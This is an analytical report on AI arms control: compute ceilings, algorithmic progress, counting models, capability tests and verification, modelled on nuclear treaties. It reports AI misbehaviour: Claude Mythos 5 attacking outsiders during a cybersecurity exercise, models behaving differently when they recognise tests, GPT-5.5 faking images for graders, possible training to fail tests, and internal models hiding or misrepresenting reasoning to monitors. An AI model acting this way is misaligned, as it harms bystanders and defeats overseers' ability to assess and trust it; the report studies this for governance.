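The closest precedent for a ceiling on training compute is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Like a compute ceiling, it restricted an activity and left existing stocks alone, including warheads far larger than 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues credit it with at least somewhat hindering the development of more destructive warheads.

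A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, about 4.2 trillion joules. Weapons improved in other ways after 1974, and a more accurate missile could destroy a hardened silo with a smaller warhead. But no advance in engineering could make a 150-kiloton explosion release more energy, so the limit on explosive power did not need regular adjustment.

A FLOP is a fixed unit of arithmetic, but governments want to limit what the finished model can do, and developers need less arithmetic each year to reach the same ability. This trend, called algorithmic progress, comes from better data as well as better algorithms.

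### How a fixed ceiling loosens

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a ceiling C(t) permits the same capability as a ceiling E(t) would have permitted at signature:

E(t) = C(t) × gᵗ

If g is 3 and the ceiling stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, then after three years:

E(3) = 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵.

That is not far below the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that ten thousand H100s perform in 100 days at 40 percent of full speed. Delay before the treaty takes effect also weakens the ceiling. START I took forty months to enter into force, and a ceiling set at signature would loosen about 39-fold over that time.

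To hold capability level, the ceiling has to fall as fast as methods improve:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ gᵗ

If the ceiling fell by a factor of three each year for seven years, the length of START I's reduction period, it would drop about 2,200-fold, from 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a single H100 could complete a run at that final ceiling in about five days. Sixteen H100s, few enough that the draft agreement would not require registering them, could do it in about eight hours.

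Reducing capability would require even deeper cuts. If a treaty lowered the ceiling tenfold in three years, governments could announce a 90 percent cut, yet developers could train models as capable as those that 2.7 times the original ceiling would have allowed at signature.

The spacing of the steps matters too. START I set deadlines at three, five and seven years. If an AI compute ceiling were lowered on those dates, each time by enough to return capability to its original level, it would be 27 times too high just before the first cut and nine times too high just before each of the other two. With yearly cuts, it would never be more than three times too high.

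Even a fixed ceiling would slow developers down. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Methods are also improving threefold a year, for a combined gain of about fifteenfold. A fixed ceiling would stop the growth in compute for developers already at the limit, but it would not directly stop the improvement in methods. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a limit on training compute alone would not pause AI development.

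### How fast methods improve

The value of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later estimates differ widely.

Several estimates are close to the original one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods, extrapolated the results to larger models, and estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. That figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, but part of the calculation depends on only two families of models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The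 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found that the training compute they needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) took a similar approach. For each level of test performance, Scher identified the models that had successively reached it with less training compute, and measured how fast the requirement fell. The weighted average was almost 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lay between 2-fold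 and 200-fold.

These comparisons rest on few models, and one unusual pair can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year. Scher's results for individual performance levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which one commenter took as proof that the method was unreliable. The commenter also blamed two inefficient models for the high average, but when Scher removed them, the average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

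Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up with an existing ability. Those developers can train on the leading model's outputs and know the goal is achievable, so progress may be slower at the frontier, where nobody has yet built such a model. The catch-up rate is the better guide to how low a ceiling must go to keep existing abilities from spreading. Frontier progress is more useful for judging whether developers can go beyond those abilities.

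Ho now thinks the true figure, including post-training, is around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he calls the evidence shoddy. The next table applies the formula to four of the estimates.

| Estimate of g | Capability that a fixed 10²⁴ limit permits after three years, in FLOP at signature | Cut needed to hold capability level for seven years | Time until the ceiling must reach 10²² |
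|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 180-fold | 6.2 years |
| 3 (the 2024 study) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,200-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10 (Ho, for Epoch AI) | 10²⁷ | 10-million-fold | 2 years |
| 20 (Scher's post) | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3-billion-fold | 1.5 years |

The last column matters because the draft lets anyone train with up to 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Once the ceiling has to fall that far, inspectors would need to know about every run this exempts. The seven-year figures for the two highest estimates are hard to believe. If methods improved 10-fold a year, the ceiling would end at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 running at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could perform in less than two minutes. Nobody has shown that methods can keep improving that fast at such a small scale.

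### Whether a ceiling would slow the improvement

All these estimates come from years when training runs were growing. If methods improve partly because developers train on a larger scale, a ceiling would also lower g.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for this. They attribute 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large runs more than small ones. At around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over roughly a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

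A ceiling would also make new methods harder to discover, because some methods look unpromising in small tests but help large models. The final steps of a schedule might therefore not need to be as steep as the formula suggests. But the evidence for this is thin, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about large models extrapolate from them by several orders of magnitude. Ho also attributes much recent progress to better data, which may depend less on scale.

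AI systems could push g the other way by doing more of the research themselves. A training ceiling would not stop this, since existing models could go on working. In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, AI capabilities would keep accelerating without growth in training compute or the number of human researchers only if each one-point rise on an index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent and think it has been rising.

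*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations with fixed hardware and a fixed number of researchers. This share depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs, so it is not a forecast. The most important input was the rate of efficiency progress, chiefly in running models, for which Tadepalli's central estimate is 2.5-fold a year. The simulations also leave out any shortage of training compute, which a ceiling would create. Negotiators would therefore have to set a schedule without knowing whether efficiency progress would speed up or slow down once reductions began.

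### What a count per run leaves out

Even with the right value of g, a limit on each run would miss several ways to improve a model.

A developer can train an existing model further. Ho cites estimates that individual post-training methods usually improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP per run, but its article on training has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on one model. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each within the limit, would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would still know about each run in advance, because it would need approval.

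A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the computation used to train the teacher. Counting only DistilBERT's own training makes it look more than thirty times as efficient, but the teacher had to be trained first.

A treaty could close this gap with an attribution rule that counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, any new model that learned from one of today's large models would then be illegal, however little compute its own training used. AI-written text is now so common online that developers might break such a rule unknowingly. Without the rule, distillation would spread existing abilities to models trained with less compute, though it would be less useful for building models more capable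 than the teacher.

Developers could also get around the limit by splitting the work among several models. A hundred specialist models, each trained with slightly less than 10²² FLOP, would together use almost 10²⁴ FLOP, and none would have to be reported. The draft counts a large search for the best training settings as a training run if the search changes the model's weights, but it has no similar rule for separate models that are used together.

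A developer could also spread one large run over many small, unregistered clusters. This would still be illegal, but inspectors might not notice. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce. A competent state might be able to disguise this traffic, and a lower size limit would mean more intrusive inspections.

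Finally, a developer can let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Ho and a colleague estimated that early "reasoning" models, which post-training had taught to do this, gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training. Longer answers take more compute to run, but they do not add to the training count. The draft's list of approved training techniques also does not cover methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Inspectors might have to monitor inference if it could make a model dangerous. Barnett notes that this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

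### Limits on research

Restricting research lowers g, the source of the problem. If restrictions halved the pace of improvement on a logarithmic scale, the yearly factor would fall from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. The ceiling would then have to fall 47-fold, instead of 2,200-fold, to keep capability constant for seven years.

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here. They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors of permitted training runs would also look for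 unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

This would be harder to verify than anything in the four arms treaties. A missile programme needs factories and flight tests, whereas a researcher can work out a better training method with a few chips and describe it to colleagues in conversation. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres would probably not open a classified research programme either. Interviews would also be much less useful if AI systems did most of the research. Even so, Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

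### Ceilings that lower themselves

A treaty could also accept that methods will improve and write the matching cuts into its text. The parties would agree on a yearly factor r, and the ceiling would fall by that factor without another vote. The capability it permitted would then be:

E(t) = C(0) × (g ÷ r)ᵗ

If the parties cut the compute ceiling each year by the same factor that algorithmic efficiency grows, the permitted capability stays level. If they choose a factor of 3 and efficiency actually grows by a factor of 10, then after three years the ceiling allows about 37 times as much effective compute as they intended. If efficiency grows by a factor of only 2.1, the ceiling allows about a third of what they intended. Someone who fears a catastrophe would prefer the second mistake, while companies and governments that want better AI would see it as an unnecessary loss.

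The parties could instead measure g each year. Inspectors would measure how much computation the best approved methods needed to reach a fixed test score, and lower the ceiling by the same proportion as that amount had fallen. The draft's monitored runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would supply some of the data. But reporting a better method would lower a developer's own ceiling, which would give it a reason to keep the method secret. The result would also depend on the test, and developers can train models to do well on a known test.

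The draft relies on officials to revise the training limits. The head of its technical body could change them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China could each veto that approval. At g = 3, a fixed ceiling loosens by only about 9 percent in 30 days. The emergency power is therefore better suited to a sudden breakthrough than to this gradual loosening, which the council would have to correct repeatedly.

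A veto on every cut favours whichever government wants to keep the ceiling where it is. It would help if scheduled cuts took effect unless both governments agreed to stop them, and if the technical body could propose faster ones. Finke examined the opposite problem, when to raise a limit, and warned that governments might reject an expert council whose view of the risks differed from their own. They would probably resist even more if the council could take away something they already had.

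However the ceiling is set, enforcing it gets harder as it falls, because smaller clusters can break it and inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden ones. At g = 3, a treaty that began by requiring registration of clusters of 16 H100s would have to require it for single chips after about two and a half years to maintain the same protection. After that it would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. A treaty that started with clusters of 1,000 would reach single chips after a little over six years, but developers could train more capable models in the meantime.

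## Limiting trained models and deployed capability

A ceiling on training leaves every finished model in use. To reduce those too, a treaty would need a rule for counting them. Negotiators could count models, running copies, or the amount of inference, or they could measure capability with tests. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, so it needs no such rule.

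### Counting models

A limit of, say, ten models per country would be easy to write down, but it would reward an owner for replacing many weak models with a few strong ones. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the AI company's two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. A developer can also produce thousands of nearly identical files by retraining a model slightly for each customer.

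Verifying that a model has been deleted is harder still. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe a disk, but they could not tell whether the owner had another copy. Missiles can also be hidden, but a hidden missile needs storage and maintenance, and a second one costs about as much to build as the first. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, and the copy does not wear out.

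A trained model could be eliminated in the arms-treaty sense, permanently and observably, only if its weights had never left a place that inspectors controlled. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. The monitoring would have to start before training finished, because nobody can prove afterwards that no copy got out. It would not help with openly released models, since their developers cannot recall the files and do not know who has them.

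### Running copies and the chips they need

A stored model has to run on chips to do anything, and chips can be counted. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights and fits more comfortably on 16. A site with 16,000 H100s could run about 1,000 copies at once, no matter how many copies of the file its owner had.

This limit on copies is only approximate. If the owner stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 8, the model needs half the memory and the same site can run twice as many copies, usually with some loss of quality. One copy can also serve many users at once, because chips process requests in batches. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how much work they do.

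The amount of inference is a better measure of work. It can be counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but the owner's software would do the counting, and some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. Limiting inference capacity, meaning the H100-equivalents that are switched on and running models, is simpler. An inspector can check that figure against the number of chips at a site and the electricity they draw.

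Whether a limit on capacity is useful depends on the danger it is meant to reduce. If one state fears that another will put millions of AI workers into its armed forces or laboratories, halving the chips roughly halves the threat. The limit does little to address the fear that a single copy could help somebody build a biological weapon, because an owner could run one copy of the trillion-weight model on 16 H100s, few enough to escape registration under the draft agreement.

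### Test scores as a unit

Limiting what models can do would be more direct. A treaty could set a maximum score on an agreed test and lower it step by step. Such tests exist, but their results depend heavily on how the tester runs them.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is one of the more realistic tests. It gives AI agents 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

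More than the models had changed. Mazeika and colleagues did not prescribe an agent program, and the July agents used one in which a second AI played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. The testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent.

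Scores also depend on who does the grading. When the testers replaced the human judges with AI ones, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D design, which a judge could discover only by opening the design file. If one state used human judges for its own models and its rival used AI judges, their scores would not be comparable.

A model's rank also depends on the test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual puzzles on which people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent of them and Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent, the reverse of their order on the freelance projects. A treaty that measured capability by these puzzles would have restricted GPT-5.5 first.

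A model can have several scores on the same test, depending on how success is counted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try, and 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

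Which of these scores a treaty should use depends on its purpose. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a model that succeeds consistently, while an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will usually fail a test that allows a single try, but over 30 independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two more reasons why test scores diverge from performance on real work: test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The paper compares AI with Epoch AI's staff on tasks such as graphic design and research planning, where the leading models scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six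 models, including the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

Under a treaty, developers would have an incentive to score low and might train a model to do badly on the test. Inspectors could respond by retraining the model or giving it better tools, but the result would still be only a lower bound on its capability. Verifying a ceiling requires an upper bound, and no amount of testing proves that nobody could get a higher score.

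### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined an incident three months earlier in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a cybersecurity exercise. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see whether they would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent.

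This looks like a large improvement, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that the exercise was testing their conduct far more often in their reasoning. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This was correct, because the exercise was a simulation, but it left open what the model would have done on the real internet.

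The models' answers to questions did not reliably predict their behavior. In a replay of the original incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it had answered, in separate questioning about the same circumstances, that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in that experiment showed the same gap between answers and behavior.

The study measured how models chose to behave, whereas a treaty would more likely test what they can do. The study found no evidence that models hid their abilities. But a model that recognises an inspection could hide them, and inspectors would have trouble telling this apart from a real inability.

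Inspection also depends on the owner's cooperation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's public models switched off. Inspectors would need the same arrangement, since whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Such access is currently voluntary, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

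### One class for each type of model

An AI treaty could borrow START I's attribution method by putting each declared model in a capability class and counting every chip that runs it at the rate for that class. If a state had 100,000 H100-equivalents running three classes of model, for example, its total would be found by multiplying the number of chips running each class by that class's rate and adding the three results.

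| Class of model | H100-equivalents running it | Units per H100-equivalent | Treaty count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Middling | 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 |
| Strong | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 250,000 |

To meet a ceiling of 200,000, the state could switch off 5,000 chips running the strong model, or keep every chip on and move about 5,600 from the strong model to the weak one, saving nine units per chip. The second option costs the owner less and still reduces the use of the strongest model. Inspectors would only have to identify the model on each group of chips, without running a new test at every visit.

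But the rates of 1, 3 and 10 are arbitrary. START I's numbers were the most warheads that each missile could legally carry. Nothing comparable determines how many weak models a strong one is worth, and the ratio probably differs between writing advertisements and designing weapons. Each government would argue for rates that favoured its own companies.

Somebody would also have to assign the classes. Negotiators could borrow START I's rule for new missiles, which combined test results with a minimum based on the missile's size:

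class = the higher of the class implied by training compute and the class implied by the best test result.

Under this rule, a developer could not get a model into a low class just by training it to fail, because the training compute would set a minimum class. That minimum would need to be revised regularly as training methods improved. Fable would get the same class as Mythos, since they share weights. This would penalise Anthropic for its safeguards, because removing them would not raise the count.

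Classes would also go out of date much faster than missile data. The Minuteman III stayed in service for decades, but Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos in September 2026 and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index at a high effort setting, compared with 16.1 percent for Fable 5 in July. A class would therefore have to apply to one exact version. Inspectors could identify that version by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters a single weight.

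### A ban on a class

An AI treaty could instead follow the INF Treaty and ban every model above some level of ability, which would remove the need for exchange rates between classes. But inspectors would need to determine whether a model exceeded that level.

Suppose the treaty banned models that complete more than 20 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In November, Anthropic put both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of freelance work, the margin of error is:

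1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 240) ≈ 5 percentage points.

The true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 26 percent, so the test could not establish that either model was illegal. Using more projects would reduce the margin of error, but slowly. Cutting it to one percentage point would take about 6,400 projects, all graded by people.

The two sides would also argue about test conditions, as the United States and Russia argued about the range of the 9M729 missile. An owner could say that its model stays below 20 percent with a $50 budget, a rival could say that it exceeds 20 percent with $150 and a better agent program, and both could be right. A legal model could also become illegal without any change to its weights if someone wrote a better agent program for it.

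The treaty could prevent this by fixing the budget and software at signature, but the models it permitted would then become more capable as tools improved. If it updated the conditions every year, owners might have to shut down models they had built lawfully. A boundary based on training compute would be easier to check from records, but as training methods improved, the same compute would produce more capable models. A list of named models with their fingerprints would give inspectors the clearest boundary, but an owner could get around it by slightly retraining a banned model, unless the ban also covered models derived from it.

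### Models that companies keep for themselves

A treaty that counted only publicly available models, which are the easiest to find, would miss more powerful models that companies keep internal. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

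If only released models counted, a company could meet every ceiling by withdrawing its products and using its best model in-house. New START left a similar gap by not limiting stored warheads. But a company can use an unreleased model all day, whereas a stored warhead has no effect until somebody loads it onto a missile. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst security incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

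Mills reports an idea that would further blur the distinction between trained models and deployed capability. Companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and sell outsiders products that draw on those models for business, science or mathematics. Customers would benefit from a model the company had never released.

An AI treaty would do better to define a deployed model as one running on any chips, whoever is using it. Non-deployed models would then be files in storage. Limiting their number would be pointless because nobody can count the copies, but the parties could require owners to keep the files at monitored sites.

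Internal models would also be the hardest to test. Mills's sources said that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. An inspector who judged a model's abilities by its written reasoning could therefore be misled. Counting the chips that run the model doesn't depend on anything it writes.

### Limits that inspectors could check

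*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that the owner has described the declared uses of chips accurately, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the first, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Power sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computation at the site, and devices on the cables could record the data sent between chips.

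Scher and Thiergart suggest checking which model is running by using sealed areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved. These could confirm that the weights in daily use are the ones inspectors tested, without revealing them. They doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that owners could get around most of the technical methods until much more research is done. They think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, though nobody knows how well these would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

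With such methods, a treaty could limit the inference capacity at registered sites, name the models allowed to run there and restrict their uses. An inspector could confirm that a site had 50,000 chips switched on, running version X of a declared model for a customer service company. If the treaty barred using AI to develop better AI, inspectors could refuse to approve a site run by a developer's research department.

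Restrictions on use would be less reliable inside an approved site. A customer's request to speed up some code might be ordinary engineering or part of a forbidden research project, and inspectors would have to read private logs to find out. Training can also resemble permitted use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust its weights to favour the attempts that succeed, so much of the computation goes into running the model. Inspectors would have to check that the weights stayed the same, and could also use the fingerprint for this.

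These checks would apply only to large operations. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The checks would not cover someone with an old copy of a model and 16 chips. Inspectors could therefore verify a reduction in the total amount of AI work a state can do, but not the removal of any particular ability.

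Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified rule, such as a maximum test score, may not achieve its purpose. A limit on capacity has the same weakness, because newer chips can run more agents per H100-equivalent. If that number kept growing by 77 percent a year, as it did over the past year, a state would have to cut its inference capacity by about 84 percent over two years to halve the number of agents it could run.

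## Which treaty features carry over to an AI drawdown

The methods in the four arms treaties work better for AI chips than for training runs or finished models, because inspectors can count chips and watch them being destroyed, as they can with weapons. The table compares the four schedules.

| | INF | START I | CFE | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Missiles and launchers, with interim ceilings in attributed warheads | Missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | Weapons in five categories | Warheads on deployed missiles plus one per bomber; missiles, launchers and bombers |
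| Baseline | Holdings in November 1987 | Holdings in September 1990 | Holdings at signature or entry into force, whichever were greater | Holdings in February 2011 |
| Wait between signature and the start of the schedule | 6 months | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| Steps before the final deadline | Interim ceilings at month 29 for intermediate-range missiles | Ceilings at months 36 and 60 | 25% of the excess by month 16, 60% by month 28 | None |
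| Final deadline | Month 18 for shorter-range missiles, month 36 for the rest | Month 84 | Month 40 | Month 84 |
| Main ways out of the count | Destruction | Destruction, or removing some of a missile's warheads | Destruction, conversion, or transfer to an ally | Destruction, conversion, or putting warheads in storage |
| Outcome | 2,692 missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 | Both sides announced in 2001 that they had met the ceilings; expired in 2009 | 95% of the cuts made on time; Russia left in 2023 | Both sides declared totals within the ceilings in 2018, but Russia disputed the American one; expired in 2026 |

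All four treaties gave the parties a right to inspect each other, which many arms control agreements do not. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, examines 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The four treaties are therefore some of the best results arms control has produced, and an AI agreement modelled on them would have to do better than most.

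### A verdict on each feature

No government has tried any of these features on AI, so the judgments below are based on the treaties' track records and on what researchers know about chips and models.

| Feature | Verdict for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rating for each type of item | Carries over with changes | Inspectors can identify a type of chip, but a rating based on speed alone leaves out its memory and its links to other chips. |
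| Declared and inspected baseline | Carries over with changes | Inspectors can count chips at declared sites, but the stock can more than double in a year, so the choice of counting date matters much more. |
| Ban on production from the first day | Carries over | Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, although the countries that host their factories would have to cooperate. |
| Removal from service before destruction | Carries over | Owners could switch chips off within weeks and destroy them later. |
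| Interim ceilings | Carries over with changes | They limit the damage if the process stops halfway, but steps two years apart are too long for AI. |
| Ceiling that never changes | Fails for training, carries over with changes for chips | Better methods allow stronger models within the same FLOP limit, and newer chips run more AI agents per H100-equivalent. |
| Destruction that others can observe | Carries over for chips, fails for models | Nobody can prove that a deleted model has no surviving copy. |
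| Reversible conversion | Carries over with changes | An owner could restore the fast links between chips confined to inference, so inspectors would have to keep checking. |
| Separate limits on deployed items and on all items | Carries over | One limit can cover the chips that are switched on and another can cover every chip. |
| Total ban on a class | Fails for a class defined by ability | A model's test score depends on the budget, the software around it and the grader. |
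| Satellites as the main check | Fails for small sites | Analysts working from public images reliably find only data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. |
| Right to leave at short notice | Carries over with changes | A state that still had its chips could begin a forbidden training run on the day it left. |

Several of these changes would require regular updates to the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that even New START had to adapt to new technology such as hypersonic weapons, and recommends that any body governing AI have strong in-house technical expertise. Both START treaties left such questions to a joint commission that decided by consensus. If an AI treaty used the same method to rate new chips, either side could block a rating it disliked, and new types of chip arrive far more often than new missiles did. The treaty could address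 this with a default rating, much as START I set a default minimum for new missiles. A new chip could count at its designer's published speed, or at a higher rating based on its memory, until the commission agreed on a different rating.

### Equal ceilings or proportional cuts

The choice of schedule matters most when one side has much more than the other. Suppose A holds 10 units of computing hardware, B holds 2, and both must come down to 1. A's excess is 9 and B's is 1. Under the CFE Treaty's shares of 25, 60 and 100 percent, A's holdings after the first deadline are:

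10 − 0.25 × 9 = 7.75.

The alternative is a series of common ceilings, set here at 6, 3 and 1. The table assumes that neither side builds anything new.

| | A, shares of excess | B, shares of excess | A's holdings as a multiple of B's | A, common ceilings | B, common ceilings | A's holdings as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| First deadline | 7.75 | 1.75 | 4.4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
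| Second deadline | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third deadline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A would prefer to cut by shares, because it would keep more of its lead for longer. B would prefer common ceilings, under which A gives up 7 of its 10 units before B gives up any. If the agreement collapsed after the second deadline, A would have 3.3 times as much as B with cuts by shares and 1.5 times as much with common ceilings. Common ceilings would also let B build up to 6 units in the first period and draw level with A, so A would probably demand a freeze on new hardware before accepting them.

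The final limit matters more to A than the schedule for reaching it, since both schedules eliminate A's lead. Negotiators could set a separate final limit for each side, as the CFE Treaty did. If A's final limit were 5 and B's were 1, making the same shares of the total cuts at each stage would take A to 8.75, 7 and 5 and B to 1.75, 1.4 and 1, leaving A with five times as much as B throughout. A could easily accept that, but the treaty would make B's inferiority permanent. Most of the bargaining would probably be over final limits between equality and this five-to-one ratio.

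### The gap between the United States and China

In an American–Chinese agreement, the United States would be A. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its lead in AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 7 to 1, even counting the chips China makes itself. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about 9 to 1. An older survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found 75 percent of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China, or 5 to 1.

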